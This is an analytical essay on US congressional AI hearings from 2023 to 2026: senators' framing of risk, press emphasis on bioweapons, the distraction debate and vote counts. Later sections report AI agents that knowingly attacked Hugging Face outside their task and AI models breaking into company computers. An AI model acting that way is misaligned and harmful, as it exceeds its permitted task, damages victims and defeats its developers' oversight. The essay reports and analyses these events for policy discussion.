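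Some of the sorting is a matter of judgement. For example, the run on open-weight models could count as misuse, and splitting the longer runs would increase Hawley's share.

People who worried about existential risk were pleased all the same. An observer who posted a *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing* online wrote that a surprising amount of the hearing was about existential risk. In *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, praised the "substantive discussion". It collected quotations about global security risks from Blumenthal, Hawley and the three witnesses, but Hawley's are about company profits and whether the Senate would act. Most of the talk of extinction came from Blumenthal and the witnesses.

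### Blumenthal's shorter timeline

Blumenthal introduced his question about superhuman AI by saying, "I think all of you agree we're not decades away," and suggested it was perhaps just a couple of years away. None of the witnesses had said so. Bengio, who answered second, repeated that it could take a couple of decades, and Amodei expected the risks from autonomous models to come later than the biological ones. Russell thought major discoveries were still needed, but he did not challenge the remark.

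Blumenthal seems to have applied the forecast for one danger to another. Amodei's forecast of two to three years was about people misusing a model to make weapons. Blumenthal had already shortened it in his opening statement, where he said that "a number of you" expected the worst biological dangers in two years and that they might come sooner.

Blumenthal's practical conclusion still holds despite the mistake, because Bengio also wanted urgent efforts within months. But repeating a forecast without its qualifications can damage the credibility of the people who made it. No superhuman AI had appeared by July 2025, and anyone who remembered only Blumenthal's version could conclude that three experts had been wrong.

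In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) describes a similar habit in the six AI hearings this subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She argues that senators repeat the industry's hopes for AI but leave out the uncertainty. One of her examples is Blumenthal's closing remark in July about curing cancer and helping to stop climate change. Her quotation ends just before he calls these "potentially productive uses", so he kept more of the uncertainty than she suggests. His remark about superhuman AI is better evidence for her point.

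Leach also criticises Blumenthal for treating AI as unstoppable. Blumenthal told the hearing that he did not expect a pause in AI development, and compared the industry to a gold rush. Bengio and Russell had signed an open letter that March asking for a pause of at least six months, but neither repeated the request at the hearing.

### Hawley's different danger

Hawley thought the "true nightmare" was a few companies controlling AI and becoming governments unto themselves, whereas the witnesses worried that people would lose control of AI.

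Bengio partly shared that concern, so he wanted many licence holders. When Amodei said that Anthropic trained Claude on written principles, including one against misinformation, Hawley replied that what counts as ethical is "in the eye of the beholder", and that Google would see nothing wrong in holding people's attention by any means. This exposed a real weakness in Amodei's answers, because even a perfectly aligned model does little to protect the public if its designers want the wrong thing, or if they and its users want different things.

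Corporate power and loss of control call for different remedies, however. Lawsuits and competition law can weaken a powerful company, but they do not make its models easier to control, and a race among more companies could make the control problem worse. Licensing a handful of frontier developers might make them safer while protecting their market position. This conflict was not discussed at the hearing because Hawley did not ask the witnesses about loss of control and they did not press him on it.

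### Social media as the warning

All four senators who spoke cited social media as a precedent. Blumenthal said the mistake there had been "to delay and disregard the dangers". Klobuchar blamed Congress for passing Section 230 and then doing nothing as the harm became clear. Blackburn said nobody had intended social media to hurt children or put them in touch with drug dealers. Hawley said Congress had talked a great deal about big technology companies but made "absolutely zero movement" towards a vote on meaningful legislation.

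Russell had also brought up social media, but to make a technical point about algorithms that pursue the wrong objective. The senators drew a lesson about timing, which supports the witnesses' case for acting early. Russell's failed negotiation also shows how companies can keep evidence of harm to themselves.

The comparison with social media does not hold for the consequences of Congress acting late. Klobuchar thought legislators could still fix some of the damage from social media, but Bengio feared that people might get only a few chances to correct a superhuman system, and nobody can undo a pandemic. Hawley's claim that "it's all the same people" was also only partly right. OpenAI and Anthropic were young companies, though Microsoft and Google had invested in them.

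The precedent was an accurate guide to what Congress would do. Blackburn hoped that the Kids Online Safety Act, which she wrote with Blumenthal, would leave committee that week, and it did. The Senate passed a version by 91 votes to 3 a year later, but that Congress ended without a House vote on it.

### Why biological weapons made the headlines

The press emphasized different points from the senators. Reuters put biological weapons in the headline of Bartz's report, *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*. IBJ, an Indianapolis paper, did the same with *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons*, its version of a story that the Press Herald in Maine also ran. The Washington Times (2023) led with the same warning and mentioned existential risk as a long-term concern, while Fox News focused on Amodei's biology study.

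One plausible explanation is that the biological warning fitted what governments already do. The threat came from terrorists and hostile states, it was projected to be two to three years away, and existing agencies already dealt with weapons and disease. Loss of control involved no human enemy, experts had not agreed on when it might happen, and no agency was responsible for it.

The coverage fits this reading but does not prove it. Amodei also spoke first, ran a company that made the technology, and chose to spend his few minutes on biology, any of which could have produced the same headlines.

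Biological weapons received less attention in the senators' own accounts of the hearing than in press reports, and Senator Richard Blumenthal's account gave them less attention than loss of control. His office's summary, *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, has six headings, of which one is "Protecting Against Autonomous & Rogue AI" and none is about biological weapons. *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, mentions big technology companies, supply chains and jobs moving abroad, but neither biological weapons nor loss of control.

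He also combined the weapon from Amodei's warning with the runaway AI from Bengio's, imagining an AI that could "on its own" develop a pandemic virus or poison Washington's water supply. This was more vivid than either warning, but it blurred the difference between a danger that Amodei thought was close and one whose timing nobody knew.

Reporters dropped qualifications as well. Bartz quoted Blumenthal as saying, "The experts building these systems are warning of human extinction." In the official record, he credits the witnesses with fact-based views on the dangers and "potentially even human extinction", but the sentence Bartz quoted does not appear. Bartz may have been quoting a text that Blumenthal's office had prepared.

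### Who was not on the panel

The panel included nobody who thought the danger remote, and it had no biosecurity specialist, lawyer, economist, trade unionist, civil rights advocate or developer of open-weight models. The gaps showed when Amodei struggled with Hawley's questions on chip factories and when Russell, who was no expert on copyright, referred Blackburn to a colleague. Nobody in the room had the independent knowledge to challenge or confirm Anthropic's biological findings.

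Blumenthal's subcommittee could have called a sceptic such as Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and worked at Meta at the time. LeCun thought fears of an AI takeover were misplaced, and he testified to the Senate Intelligence Committee that September. The subcommittee later heard from a wider range of witnesses. Leach's list includes a law professor in September 2023 and New Hampshire's chief election official in 2024. She counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, but says elsewhere that 21 people testified, so the industry's exact share is unclear.

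At the end of the July hearing, Blumenthal celebrated "bipartisan unanimity" that the federal government had to give guidance. The unanimity was among two Democrats and two Republicans who had questioned three witnesses with broadly similar views.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Critics had complained for months that focusing on extinction meant neglecting the people AI was already hurting. *Big bang, low bar*, which defends taking the risk seriously, quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Leach makes the same criticism of the hearings, arguing that promises and fears about the future distract from current harms such as automated scams against older people and AI's energy use.

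The July hearing gives limited support to Leach's argument. Klobuchar asked about the scams Leach has in mind, and senators spent more than four times as many runs of questions on familiar harms as on loss of control. But no senator asked about energy, and the closest anyone came to raising discrimination was Blackburn's story about the playlist.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim on the public in three experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely and how serious these outcomes were.

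In the first and third experiments, the extinction stories raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The stories did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which people thought more likely in any case. In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment, which had 4,800 people.

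This is good evidence against the idea that frightening people about the future makes them indifferent to the present. It is weaker evidence about Congress, because senators have limited staff and hearing days, while a survey participant can rate two problems highly without giving anything up. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the finding doesn't settle what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

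Legislators' actions also give little support to the criticism. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found the criticism largely unsupported, including when applied to politicians. *Regulating AI* (2026) compared reports by state AI committees with research on how people use computers. The committees covered misinformation about as often as the researchers (44% of reports against 46% of papers) but gave significantly less attention to severe, unlikely events. In Congress, Klobuchar and Ted Cruz sponsored the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. Congress has passed nothing comparable on catastrophic risk.

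Extinction may be a poor subject for a politician. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports that when messages were tested on 1,063 people, existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children did best. Hawley had told the 2023 hearing that his priorities were workers, kids, consumers and national security, which were already close to the themes that moved the public.

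### Who gains from the warnings

The other common criticism is that the warnings serve the companies. The Press Herald's 2023 story noted that exaggerating AI's power could help companies sell it. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026), published in the left-wing *American Prospect*, suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI might want a slowdown because they were spending so much money. Republicans also dismissed the warnings as a money grab, according to Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026).

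The first accusation is that companies frighten people to sell more AI, and the second is that they do it so they can build less. Either could be true of a particular company at a particular time, but a criticism that fits both behaviours is hard to test. A company can also profit from a warning that is true. The criticism applies poorly to Bengio and Russell, who had no AI product to sell.

Kokotajlo offered the senators a more useful test in 2026. He said that if the leading companies really slow down, the trend in their progress towards automating AI research will bend downwards, and outsiders will be able to see that the companies were not merely seeking favourable rules or good publicity.

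### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic after four months as a researcher, wrote on X that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, agreed and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. Coxon gave up his shares in the company, as Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. This is a reason to think he was sincere, but it doesn't show that he was right.

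Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for action that week. Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) quotes Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, as saying that Washington needed to wake up. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted the House to hold a special session. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* (2026) contrasts the rush of proposals with years of limited action. Klobuchar had asked about elections, scams and social media in 2023, and was now negotiating an AI safety bill with Cruz and John Thune. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites unnamed sources who said Coxon's resignation largely prompted it.

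Others were unmoved. President Trump said he had no such concerns, and Republican leaders in the House showed little urgency. One senior Democrat on a House committee told Solender anonymously that people who made such extreme predictions usually damaged their own credibility. The member also thought committee staff would be wasting their time learning about AI in depth if a special committee could do it for them. That is a small sign that attention in Congress is scarce, as the distraction argument assumes.

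In 2023 three eminent scientists gave much the same warning under oath, weeks after more than 350 people had signed a statement about extinction, and Congress did little. Coxon was far less well known, but the later warning got more of a response, probably because AI models had been breaking into real companies' computers that summer. Loss of control now had some of the concreteness that the biological warning had in 2023, because there was an incident with a known culprit, date and victim (Hugging Face).

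On 30 September Hawley chaired a hearing of a homeland security subcommittee. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's page for it, *Rogue AI* (2026), gives the subtitle "Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Kokotajlo told the subcommittee that about a thousand AI agents had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face and had known that it was outside their task. He complained that OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents, and for only six days on its premises. He asked for much more transparency, and for companies to cut the share of compute they use for AI research from around half to about 10%.

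Hawley had taken up the danger he passed over in 2023, but his remedy had hardly changed. He wanted AI developers to face product-liability standards, according to Krishnan (2026) in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*. Liu (2026) quoted him in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* as saying, "If you break it, you pay for it." Hawley said Altman had declined an invitation to testify. The day before, a legal advocacy group had sued OpenAI over the attack under California's existing law on computer access. OpenAI called the suit completely without merit.

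The bipartisan agreement that Blumenthal had praised had weakened. Liu describes senators divided over whether slowing down would let China take the lead. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley was at odds with much of his party and with the White House.

### Counting the believers

Two projects have tried to measure opinion in Congress as a whole. *What Washington says about AGI*, published in January 2026, used one AI model to search for every member's public statements and another to score them. It listed only about 20 members who took artificial general intelligence seriously, about a third of whom worried mainly about losing a race to China. The list includes Blumenthal and Hawley but not Klobuchar or Blackburn, and its quotation from Blumenthal comes from his opening statement in July 2023. The search found no substantial statement on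 AI from 151 members.

In *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, Amram (2026) counted again in November and rated 42 senators and 120 representatives in the next Congress as having taken catastrophic risk seriously in their statements. An AI model graded the members first, and he then checked the grades of nearly all the senators but fewer of the representatives.

The rise from about 20 to 162 exaggerates the change because the first project measured belief in very capable AI, the second measured concern about catastrophe on a different scale, and the membership changed after the November election. Attitudes had probably still shifted a great deal, since dozens of members spoke up in a single week in September. But expressing concern doesn't commit a member to a particular bill, and most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so even if all 42 senators backed the same bill, it would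 be 18 votes short.
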